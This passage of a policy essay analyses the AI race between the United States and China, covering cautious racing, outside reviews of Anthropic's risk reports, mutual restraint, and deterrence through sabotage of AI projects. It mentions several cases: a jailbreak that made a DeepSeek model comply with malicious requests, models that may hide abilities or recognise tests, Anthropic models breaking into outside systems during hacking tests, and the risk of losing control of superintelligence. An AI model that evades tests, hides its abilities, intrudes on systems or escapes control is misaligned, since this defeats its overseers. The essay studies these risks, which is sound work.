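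The estimate is less reassuring in another case Astral Codex Ten considers, where ten rules each add 10% to the cost of training rather than 1%. Together they would double the cost and take four to seven months off the lead. The measured American lead is only about four to nine months, which is also much less than a tenfold advantage in computing power should give. Smuggling and distillation may explain the shortfall, as Anthropic believes, or computing power may matter less than both estimates assume.

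More importantly, the estimate covers testing and paperwork but not a pause. Astral Codex Ten leaves that out because most people who want a pause want China to pause too. But a cautious racer has to be ready to stop alone, and a three-month delay would set it back 15 to 30 times as much as the rules would. A government power to block models, like the one Amodei proposes, could cause almost no delay or many months of it, depending on how often officials used it.

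The post also leaves out rules on how people use AI, such as Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, and treats them as AI ethics rather than safety. It expects these rules to do more damage than safety rules because they discourage schools and small businesses from adopting AI at all, and it considers adoption China's greatest strength.

### Knowing when to spend the lead

A leader that wants to spend part of its lead on safety has to know how long the lead is. If it believes it is nine months ahead and pauses for six, but is really only four months ahead, its rival will overtake it. It could plan on the lowest estimate of its lead, but then it would have much less time for safety.

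A competitor also has to notice when its systems become dangerous. Anthropic's best tests of how well its models can do research tasks are no longer informative because the models score too well, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's assessment of its own models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold that was supposed to give early warning. A developer could miss the moment when it had planned to start slowing down.

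Even a leader with perfect information would be tempted to put off slowing down, because next year's systems will be more dangerous than this year's and it seems sensible to save the time for them. Sometimes this is right. Carlsmith hopes that AI systems will eventually do much of the safety research, and a month with thousands of capable AI researchers could be worth more than a year without them. But the same reasoning applies at every level of capability, so a developer that keeps following it will reach the most dangerous system without having used its lead, and it will have made a habit of not stopping.

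Stopping also sets a developer back further than it used to. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At double the speed, a developer that stops for three months misses as much progress as it once would have in six. Safety researchers may also get more done in those three months with AI's help, but only if the developer gives them the computing power.

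One remedy is to decide in advance what would make the developer stop, and have someone else enforce that decision. Carlsmith would make it illegal to proceed until a neutral third party had certified that a system met clear safety standards. He is more optimistic about national regulation than about international agreements, though fairly pessimistic about both. Unlike export controls on China, a national law would also slow American competitors.

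### What chip controls do to the rival

Keeping chips from China gives it a stronger reason to make its own, as Yang argues. Anthropic replies that China was already trying, since its Made in China 2025 strategy and national chip fund both began years before the export controls, and that its factories still can't make advanced chips in large numbers. Astral Codex Ten adds that China is so determined to be self-sufficient that it would build a chip industry even if it could buy American chips, and would use both. The post also finds no sign that scarcity has made Chinese developers more efficient than American ones.

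These replies show that China would have wanted its own chips anyway, but the controls may still have made it try harder. Whether the controls help a cautious racer depends on when dangerous systems arrive. Astral Codex Ten forecasts that China's chip industry will take a decade or more to catch up. If dangerous systems come by 2028, the controls lengthen the lead when it is most useful, and any extra Chinese factories come too late. If the systems come in the late 2030s, the controls may have helped create a stronger rival.

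The controls also need political support for as long as the strategy lasts. Nvidia has lobbied to sell more advanced chips to China, and the office that polices smuggling had only about $50 million a year to enforce the chip controls. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that OpenAI has stopped supporting the controls.

The objection that careful racers breed distrust is harder to answer. From Beijing, a careful American racer looks much like a reckless one, since both buy as many chips as they can, keep them from China and guard their research. The careful racer's stated aims may not help either. Amodei wants the democratic coalition to be able to "contain and outcompete" repressive regimes. Anthropic says it supports talks with Chinese experts on safety, and thinks they will go best when America is far ahead. A long lead may give America more bargaining power, but a Chinese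 official has no reason to assume that America would use it to work on safety rather than to dominate China.

An outside evaluator could help by reviewing a developer's private evidence and publishing a verdict. METR did this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was able to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers go faster. Keeping such evidence secret helps protect a developer's lead, but it also makes it harder for the developer to prove that it is being careful.

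### Is the care real?

Cautious racing makes the world safer only if the leader is more careful than its rival, which is also the belief behind the saviour premium. Some evidence suggests that American developers are more careful than Chinese ones. In an American government test that Anthropic cites, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. But this evidence is mostly about misuse, and even the more careful developer may not be careful enough.

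In August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its own models as low, up from very low in its previous assessment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) conducted an outside review of that rating for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the rating was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They also found the company's evidence far from adequate to rule out misalignment, and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

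They thought the frontier was probably still inside what Carlsmith calls the safety range, but because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the range was wide. That safety disappears as the models improve. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) itself lists some of the reasons for doubt, including that models may have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes and may recognise tests more often than it thinks.

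The review had limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. But an earlier review had reached a similar verdict. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February report on automated research and agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no".

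Anthropic has also missed problems in its own operations. In August it disclosed that it had overlooked a gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse for eleven months. In July, after searching about 141,000 records, it reported three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how staff later found a fourth incident in records the search had missed, while gathering material for METR. Outside review can therefore be useful even before the reviewers have read anything. Anthropic published all this itself, which a developer that only pretended to care might not have done.

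Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to restrain it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Anthropic can also withdraw METR's access, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator. METR's reviews are critical enough to suggest that these ties haven't silenced it, but it can't make Anthropic stop.

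### Do commitments survive competition?

The record of safety promises is mixed. OpenAI reportedly never gave its alignment team the computing power it had promised, and Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause even if its competitors did not. Mowshowitz reproduces a list of reasons to doubt Anthropic that the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin gave in October 2026. The list includes the dropped commitment, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a second safety framework with no binding rules on how the company uses its models internally.

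Amodei defended the new policies as necessary flexibility. He had argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a fixed list of requirements could direct 95% of a company's compliance work to things that turn out not to matter, while missing some of the biggest dangers. This is a reasonable argument for revising the list. But a company that can revise rules because they seem mistaken can also revise them because they have become expensive, and outsiders will find it hard to tell which has happened.

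Amodei also gave Calvin a list of Anthropic's sacrifices: it had delayed its Mythos model, put strict biological safeguards on its products, backed safety laws when they were unpopular, and refused to sell to Chinese-owned companies. Mowshowitz accepts that these were real sacrifices, although he thinks other considerations forced some of them. They show that a developer will give up revenue for safety while competing hard, but not that it will give up its position in the race. None of them was a pause in development. Delaying a product keeps it from criminals and reduces sales, but the company can still use the model to build the next one.

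His explanation of the company's strategy suggests why. He calls it a "race to the top", in which Anthropic raises industry standards by showing that responsible development is possible. He says this works much better for a company at the frontier. Calvin's list includes Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". A company that believes this can use part of its lead for safety work, but has a reason never to use all of it. If it had a six-month lead and a system that needed a year of safety work, it would have to fall behind or carry on before the work was finished, unless its rival also stopped.

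## Why is mutual restraint argued to be more stable?

If a careful leader needs more time for safety work than its lead allows, it can finish that work only if its rival stops too. *The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman, gives a reason the rival might want to stop. The argument starts from two assumptions made by people who favour racing. The first is that superintelligence would give the state that builds it a decisive military advantage over all others. The second is that states are rational, put their own survival first, and understand what superintelligence could do.

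On these assumptions, a racing state faces three dangers. Its rivals may attack before it completes the system. If they don't, it may lose control of the system. If it keeps control, the few people in charge may escape every domestic check on their power. Each danger gets worse as the advantage from winning becomes more decisive, so the assumption used to justify racing also weakens the case for it.

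### The motive to attack first

If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent, a rival's project to build it would threaten a state's survival, and the state would have to stop the project before it succeeded. Katzke and Futerman expect the targets to be data centres and chip factories. The attacker might use hacking, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons, and gamble that the war would stay limited. They cite a war game about a race to very advanced AI in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

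They see only three ways for a racer to avoid this danger:

- Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence means. But then they wouldn't be racing, and it would have no reason to hurry.
- It might hide how close it was. But rivals can watch its energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers.
- Its rivals might expect to win. But that requires a race so close that nobody can spare any time for safety.

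The last of these is a problem for cautious racing, because a long lead provides time for safety work but also gives the rival its strongest motive to attack. Espionage poses a similar problem. If spies can steal the leader's model, the project helps the rival, but if they can't, the rival has more reason to use force.

The first point is weaker than it looks. Aschenbrenner thought China would race once its leaders understood what AGI meant. Someone who believes that has a reason to race now, before they understand it, and would face little risk of attack for a while.

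*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives other reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not destroy the rival's programme. It is also hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and a state might take that risk again if its rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. A race would also add to tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

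A leader might be able to reduce the danger without stopping development. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) use "restraint" to mean that the United States would build powerful AI but show that it wouldn't use it to threaten other countries' survival. A rival has a strong reason to attack only if it believes that AI can bring dominance, that the United States is about to achieve it, and that the United States would use it against them. Suppose the rival gives each of these three claims a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true. It then sees a 12.5% chance of disaster. If American promises lower the third probability to 20%, the overall chance falls to 5%, which might be low enough to prevent a war.

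Patell and Guest concede that such promises are hardest to believe when they matter most. A government that could dominate the world might no longer care about its reputation for keeping promises, and a later government might have different aims. The US government also cannot easily distance itself from what American companies do. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

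### Losing control, and losing democracy

Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely people are to lose control of superintelligence, but they argue that the assumption behind racing makes losing control worse and more likely. It would be worse because a system that can defeat every other army can also defeat its owner's. Dominance also probably requires very fast improvement, since slow improvement would give rivals time to catch up or intervene. Methods that controlled last month's system might then fail on this month's, and there would be little time to invent new ones.

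Their third danger is that whoever controlled the system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have the same advantage over the rest of the country that the country had over its rivals. Aschenbrenner fears a dictator whose robot soldiers never rebel, but an American leader could have such soldiers too. One protection would be an AI that refused illegal orders. But deciding which orders it should refuse is a political question as well as a technical one, and a fast, secret project would leave the public out of that decision.

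The danger of concentrated power is a strong argument against racing to protect democracy, but it is less likely to deter the people who decide whether to race. A president, party leader or chief executive who expects to control the system may find that power attractive. China's leaders have no liberal democracy to protect, although they might fear a coup by whoever ran the project. The argument that both governments would prefer restraint therefore depends mainly on the risks of war and loss of control.

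### What the trust dilemma proves

All three dangers threaten even a state that races alone. If its rival may attack it or its own AI may overpower it, that state may prefer that nobody builds superintelligence. This preference turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma.

Restraint is more stable in this game because a state that expects its rival to hold back doesn't want to cheat. Each side only needs enough evidence to be reasonably confident that the other is holding back, rather than a punishment severe enough to outweigh a constant temptation to cheat. But Katzke and Futerman accept that if one state races, the other should too, so mutual racing is also stable. Their argument explains why two governments might keep an agreement, but it doesn't show how they could stop a race that has already begun.

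The argument for restraint also depends on the size of the dangers. In one of their own examples, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it. If it doesn't, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it, and it regards Chinese dominance as just as bad as losing control. Building is then the rational choice. Restraint becomes the better choice if it would cut the chance of a Chinese project to below 10%, or if the risks of war and a coup add more than ten percentage points to the danger of building. Both are plausible, but neither follows from the assumptions that motivate the race.

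### Five risks and four tables

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion from a wider set of dangers. They call an outcome catastrophic if it kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad, and they list five ways AGI could cause one:

1. Misaligned AGI takes power from people.
2. A person or group uses obedient AGI to seize power.
3. A state starts a war to stop its rival getting AGI.
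4. Rapid change causes one disruption after another until society can no longer recover.
5. People gradually hand control to obedient AI systems because their competitors do.

These risks depend on different assumptions, so a reason to dismiss one is seldom a reason to dismiss the others. If each of the five risks is independent and has a 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening is about 23%. Solving alignment completely would remove only the first risk and lower that chance to about 19%. If racing doubled each risk to 10%, the chance of at least one would be about 41%. Each risk can also return, since a country that prevents misuse of its first AGI might fail to prevent misuse of a later one.

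The figures are only an illustration, and the risks aren't fully independent, since all five depend on AI becoming very capable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also note that one risk being lower can make another higher, because if AGI turns out to be easy to control, a would-be dictator can make better use of it. Some of the danger would exist even without a race, so the case for restraint depends on how much danger racing adds, which they expect to be a lot.

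They then turn their arguments into a series of payoff tables, changing one number at a time. Each row below gives one country's payoffs:

| Step | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | When holding back is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Never |
| Racing is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | **1** | 0 | Never |
| The winner may not dominate | 3 | **3** | 1 | 0 | Never; equal if the rival is certain to hold back |
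| Cooperation reduces the risks | **5** | 3 | 1 | 0 | If the rival is more than one-third likely to hold back |

The five risks and the harm that racing does to safety research explain the change from 2 to 1 in the second row, and doubts about dominance explain the change in the third. Neither change makes holding back the better choice, and only the last step produces a trust dilemma.

The second row seems too favourable to racing. A country that races alone still faces the risks of misaligned AGI, a power grab and preventive war, although it may be under less pressure to cut corners. If these risks lowered the payoff of racing alone from 4 to below 3, the game would be a trust dilemma even if the winner was certain to dominate. Katzke and Futerman make this argument.

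The last row may be too favourable to restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the payoff from 3 to 5 because countries that cooperate can share safety research, agree on rules and reduce the chance of war. They also include the benefits of deterrence, although they are unsure whether states should pursue it. Two countries that held back without cooperating would gain much less. If the payoff were 3.5, each would need to be more than two-thirds sure that the other would hold back.

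### Would it be safer to get there faster?

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers for RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues disagree about whether going slowly is safer. In her chapter, "Racing Toward Clarity", Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when states know that something powerful is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are or what would provoke them. She compares this period with 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba while deeply uncertain about each other.

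If uncertainty causes wars, a quicker transition that rivals can observe would leave less time for mistakes. Kreps also expects AGI to help governments understand each other once it exists. They could use it to predict how a blockade would affect the other country's politics, or whether a proxy conflict was likely to spread. If both sides' systems made similar forecasts, the governments would be less likely to misread each other.

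In another chapter, Miles Brundage argues that speed is itself dangerous, because competitors in a hurry cut corners. AI companies used to hold some models back for many months, but by 2025 they were typically giving outside testers only days or weeks. Brundage also worries about a "flash war", in which automated weapons respond to each other and cause great harm before people can step in, much as trading programs did in the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. The Cold War powers had years to develop hotlines and ideas about deterrence, whereas AI might change the balance of power in weeks.

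The disagreement is partly about whether racing would lower the total risk of war. If the uncertain period would last 20 years with a 1% chance of war each year, the total risk is about 18%. Halving the period cuts that to about 10% if the yearly risk stays the same. But if racing also doubles the yearly risk, the total returns to about 18%, and if it triples the yearly risk, the total rises to about 26%. Kreps's argument therefore holds only if racing raises the yearly risk by a smaller factor than it shortens the period, and Brundage gives good reasons to expect the opposite.

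Kreps also assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027, computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If AGI is that close, speeding up can shorten the uncertain period only a little, and it takes away time that safety researchers badly need.

Her historical example doesn't support her argument much either. The crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba came after the atomic bomb, so its arrival didn't end the uncertainty. Ending it took satellites, negotiations and experience, all of which needed time.

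Much of the benefit in Kreps's argument comes from openness rather than speed. She assumes that governments can see each other's test results and use of computing power, which they could also do if development were slow. A race makes this openness harder, because secrets are more valuable to competitors who are close to winning. Kreps herself calls this a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that is open while its rival is secretive may fall behind. But she identifies a real weakness in some forms of restraint. If two countries stop announcing their progress and each suspects the other of continuing in secret, they could be in more danger than if they had developed AI quickly in the open.

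James Fearon thinks AGI is unlikely to free anyone from the threat of nuclear retaliation, contrary to what much of this debate assumes. A weaker state could disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks, smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities, or choose its plan of attack by tossing coins, which even a superintelligence would lack the information to predict. If Fearon is right, it is not worth racing recklessly to build AGI first or starting a preventive war to stop a rival's project. He is more worried that AGI would help terrorists make weapons of mass destruction.

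He also doubts that defining superintelligence is useful, since we can't currently conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being unlikely. Before modern medicine, nobody could have described a virus, but biological weapons turned out to be possible. Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, so the fear of losing a nuclear deterrent could cause an attack even if the deterrent was safe. The Manhattan Trap can therefore apply even to states that wrongly believe AGI would bring dominance.

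### What if the other side is certain to race?

In the final table from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, a state that knows its rival will race should race too, because its payoff is then 1 rather than 0. They add that this might be wrong if the risks of a race, such as human extinction, are much worse than domination by a rival. If the payoff for mutual racing were −1, holding back would be better whatever the rival did.

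In the model by Roussel and colleagues, whether pausing is rational depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. In one case, two equal states compete in a winner-take-all contest, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if the winner raced and the lower of the paper's two levels of uncertainty about the technology. If both race, each has a 42.5% chance of winning safely. If one pauses, its own chance of a safe win falls by 24 percentage points to about 18%, while the risk of catastrophe falls by less than three points to about 12%. Pausing is therefore rational only if, compared with a safe defeat, a catastrophe is at least 8.9 times as bad as victory is good. If the rival pauses too, that threshold is only 1.6.

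Whether a state should pause while its rival races depends heavily on its position. On the same assumptions, a leader with a 90% chance of winning an even contest should pause if the figure is above about 1, while a laggard with a 10% chance should pause only if it is above about 17. The leader has more reason to pause alone because it gives up little of its chance of winning and is more likely to be the one whose AI causes the catastrophe.

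Someone who thinks foreign domination is as bad as extinction would put the figure at zero, and a better estimate of how bad extinction would be could not change their answer. This was the logic of the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Hendrycks and colleagues fear that the same reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

Mutual restraint also means different things in the two models. In Roussel and colleagues' model, states that pause still compete, but more safely, and one of them eventually wins. Katzke and Futerman want states not to build superintelligence at all, so that neither has to fear being dominated by the other. This makes restraint more attractive, but only if both expect it to last, because much of the fear remains if they expect the pause to end in a race.

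A state can seldom know that its rival would race no matter what. Even a rival already racing may be doing so only because it expects the other side to race. Governments also don't always act as if they are committed to racing. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports and allowed Nvidia to send its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

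A state can test its rival's intentions by holding back first, provided the rival can see that it has done so. Suppose the rival will certainly race if the first state does, but may either follow or race anyway if the first state holds back. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final payoffs, racing gives the first state 1, while holding back gives it 5 if the rival follows and 0 if it doesn't. The test is therefore worth making if the rival has more than a one-in-five chance of following. It can be worth making at even lower odds if the first state can detect a refusal quickly and start racing again before it has lost much ground. But if AGI is only weeks away and the first to reach it would dominate, there may be no time to start again. A state that wants to try this should therefore do so early, while it would lose only part of its lead if the rival refused.

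## Can the threat of sabotage hold back a reckless competitor?

A state that fears a reckless rival can threaten to sabotage the rival's AI project. In March 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues based a strategy on that threat and called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Each major power would sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the others through superintelligence. If every government expects this, none has much to gain from trying, because its project would probably fail.

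States have the same motive for sabotage as for a preventive war, whether or not the rival would keep control of its superintelligence. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that they also have the means. The most advanced AI needs data centres so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Most developers have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore think that MAIM already describes relations between the AI powers, whether or not anyone has adopted it as a policy.

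States would start by spying on a rival's project. They would then covertly interfere with its training runs, then hack it openly, and bomb data centres only if everything else failed. Each step does more damage than the last and brings a greater risk of war. The early steps also warn the target, while there is still time to negotiate, of what its rival won't tolerate.

The proposal includes measures to stop sabotage, or the threat of it, from leading to war. Governments would keep discussing which projects they regarded as threats. They would build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill few people, and would not fortify them in ways that a rival might see as preparation for a bid for dominance. They would also let each other check what the data centres were doing. Hendrycks and Khoja want the arrangement to last only for some years, until states can move to a more stable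 one based on verification.

### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

MAIM takes its name from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which neither superpower could attack without the other destroying it in return. The two work quite differently:

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What the threat would destroy | Cities and armed forces | An AI project |
| When a state carries it out | After an attack | Before the rival's project succeeds |
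| What sets it off | A missile launch, visible within minutes | Research progress, gradual and partly hidden |
| Chance that it works | Close to certain | Unknown |
| How soon the target recovers | Decades, if ever | Months or years, by rebuilding or moving the work |
| How long it has to last | Indefinitely | Some years |

Timing matters most, because a state that waits for proof of a rival's superintelligence may by then be unable to respond, so it has to act on a forecast. A nuclear power can wait for proof of an attack, since its surviving weapons can still destroy the attacker.

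In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work and think MAIM clearly lacks four of them: an obvious line that nobody may cross, a visible trigger, certainty about who attacked, and a shared understanding of the rules. They also doubt that the means of retaliation would survive a first strike, that retaliation would succeed, and that AI, unlike a warhead, would stay under its owner's control.

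Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM isn't a form of retaliation, so it doesn't need a force that can survive an attack. They add that the saboteur doesn't have to be identified, because a project that keeps breaking down is a bad investment either way. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

This answers some of the seven objections, but it makes a visible trigger and a clear line more important, because a state that acts first can't justify itself by citing an earlier attack. Iran is also an easier target than China or the United States, since it has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A closer precedent is the American nuclear monopoly of the late 1940s, when the United States could have attacked the Soviet bomb programme and chose not to.

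Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that MAIM inverts Cold War logic. He argues that peace lasted because neither side could strike first and escape retaliation, whereas MAIM makes striking first the policy. This is a little unfair, because nuclear deterrence also required each side to leave something exposed. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1972 that limited missile defences and so kept their cities vulnerable, as MAIM would keep data centres vulnerable. But a country with missile submarines at sea can wait out a false alarm, and MAIM offers nothing similar to a country that fears it is about to lose everything. Tan describes the same pressure not to wait in claiming that an AGI race has no second strike, as does an article for the Lowy Institute.

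### Would a racer stop?

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr criticised MAIM in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, published by RAND. One of their objections is that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and suffers sabotage, so it might as well continue the programme.

This objection works only if sabotage would leave a racer worse off than if it had held back. In the prisoner's dilemma in Section 1, a country gets 4 by racing alone and 3 if both hold back. Suppose sabotage stops a racer with probability s. If the racer then loses only its project and ends up with the 3 it would have got by holding back, racing is worth 4(1 − s) + 3s, or 4 − s. That is more than 3 unless sabotage always succeeds, so the threat doesn't deter. If sabotage leaves the racer with 2, because it has wasted money and goodwill, racing is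 worth 4 − 2s, and the threat deters once sabotage works more than half the time. If the racer ends up with 0, a success rate above a quarter is enough.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race. That state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down. It might also avoid the riskiest methods if its rivals had threatened sabotage specifically over those. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least know what it intended. This is a more modest claim than saying that MAIM deters racing, because the race would continue, with each side putting some of its effort into defence and sabotage.

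Mutual sabotage might not change who is ahead. Suppose the United States leads by six months and Chinese sabotage sets it back by nine. China is now three months ahead, and the United States has the stronger motive for sabotage. If the United States also sets China back by nine months, it leads by six again. Both countries have lost nine months, which makes the world safer only if somebody uses the time for safety work.

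In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate, Delaney expects that a state would provoke escalation if it sabotaged its rival while racing ahead itself. But he also thinks a government frightened enough to attack a superintelligence project would probably accept limits on its own project. If he is right, sabotage could lead to a negotiated slowdown instead of a cycle of attacks.

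### Progress that satellites can't see

A state can count a rival's chips, photograph its data centres and estimate its electricity use, but it can't detect a better algorithm this way. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data may be as important a sign of progress as hardware. DeepSeek's R1 model, which cost far less to develop than its American competitors, surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025.

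Arnold worries that American spies could miss a new kind of model that put China far ahead. He also worries that they might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service, conclude that it was rushing to build superintelligence, and set off a needless conflict.

False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that the rival is making a dash for dominance. Suppose also that an intelligence agency would notice a real dash 90% of the time, but would raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. When the alarm sounds, the chance that it is real is about 32%. If openness about data centres cut the false alarm rate from 10% to 1%, that chance would rise to about 83%. A state that wants to avoid an attack therefore has a reason to let its rivals see that it isn't making a dash.

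But a competitor also has reasons to hide its progress. Arnold points out that spying to monitor a rival's progress is hard to distinguish from spying to steal its methods, and each side might spread false information to seem less advanced than it is. Development could also move too fast for anyone to check a suspicion before acting on it.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely in a race to superintelligence, but say this is true with or without MAIM. They also expect the dangerous stage to last months or years, which would leave time to respond. They are right that states will spy on each other and plan for sabotage whatever theorists recommend. But mistaken suspicions are more dangerous when states have a policy of acting on them, so the openness that MAIM calls for matters more than it would in an ordinary rivalry.

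### Where is the line?

Even with perfect information, a state wouldn't know when to act. Wildeford and Delaney call this the "salami slicing problem". If a racer adds a few more chips and runs a slightly larger training run each month, no single step seems serious enough to justify a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research without human help. They distinguish this from today's research, where AI assists people. They agree that a vague threshold such as "AGI" would be useless, but they don't think the line has to be exact. The United States has suggested that it might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested this threat by taking down its power grid.

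Wildeford and Delaney cite the same American policy, from the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, as a reason why China might not dare to sabotage American AI. A vague threat can deter a saboteur as well as a racer.

The proposed line also falls where progress is hardest to measure. METR couldn't be sure whether Anthropic's models had crossed their early-warning threshold, even with the company's help. A foreign intelligence agency would have even more trouble telling when AI had stopped assisting researchers and started replacing them.

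### From hacking to missiles

Mazarr, restating the RAND critique, says that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't credible. A saboteur might not need to hit that many, because a few sites hold much of the computing power for the largest training runs. But even one missile could start a war. Delaney notes that China doesn't seem able to strike American soil with a long-range missile that Washington would recognise as non-nuclear. American leaders would have to decide how to respond before they knew whether the warhead was nuclear.

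Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr feared that the two sides would watch each other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state can start with small acts of sabotage and escalate slowly, which gives the other side time to back down. They regard the bid for dominance as the real aggression and sabotage as self-defence. They expect international norms to change once governments understand what superintelligence could do.

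Norms about attacking data centres may already be changing. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. But attacking an American company's property in the Gulf is very different from attacking the American mainland.

MAIM's main weakness is that the attacks a state would be most willing to carry out are the least likely to stop a determined racer. Countries often hack each other, so a threat to hack a rival's AI project is easy to believe, but the project might recover within weeks. Destroying its data centres would cause a long delay, but few governments would risk nuclear war to do it.

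### Three claims behind the threat

Delaney reduces the case for MAIM to three claims, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. Each estimate assumes that the claims above it are true:

| Claim | Delaney's estimate | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| China expects American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | 70% | Many influential people in China doubt that today's methods lead to superintelligence |
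| China then delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage | 60% | It may fear retaliation, or expect to catch up by copying |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% | It may think China is bluffing, or move its AI work underground |

Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works. If we were certain of the first claim, the chance would rise to only 36%, and certainty about either of the others would raise it to 42%. All three claims would need to be about 80% likely for MAIM to be more likely than not to work. The estimates are Delaney's own judgements. They also leave out the best outcome for MAIM, in which the threat works without China ever having to carry it out.

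The first claim has become harder to judge. A reader commenting on the review doubted that elderly Party leaders would ever be sure enough that they would lose to risk a war, since China's technology companies could always assure them that the country was close behind. Chinese models did stay close behind in 2026, which makes that assurance more plausible, but November's *Qiushi* essay suggests that at least some people in the Party take the danger seriously.

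Another reader was more confident that China would use milder forms of sabotage, such as hacking, and gave the three claims 90%, 95% and 70%, for a combined probability of about 60%. This reader doubted that hacking alone would slow the United States much, and gave direct strikes only a 20% chance, which would lower the combined probability to about 13%.

Supporters of MAIM could make the first claim more likely to be true by warning Chinese leaders about superintelligence, and Delaney lists this among the policies that would suit them. But the warnings might backfire, because the belief that makes MAIM's threat credible also makes a war more likely if the threat fails. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, studies what would tempt states into such a war, and the newsletter Import AI describes RAND research suggesting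 that an attack is most likely if leaders believe in powerful AI.

### Strikes and shelters in 2026

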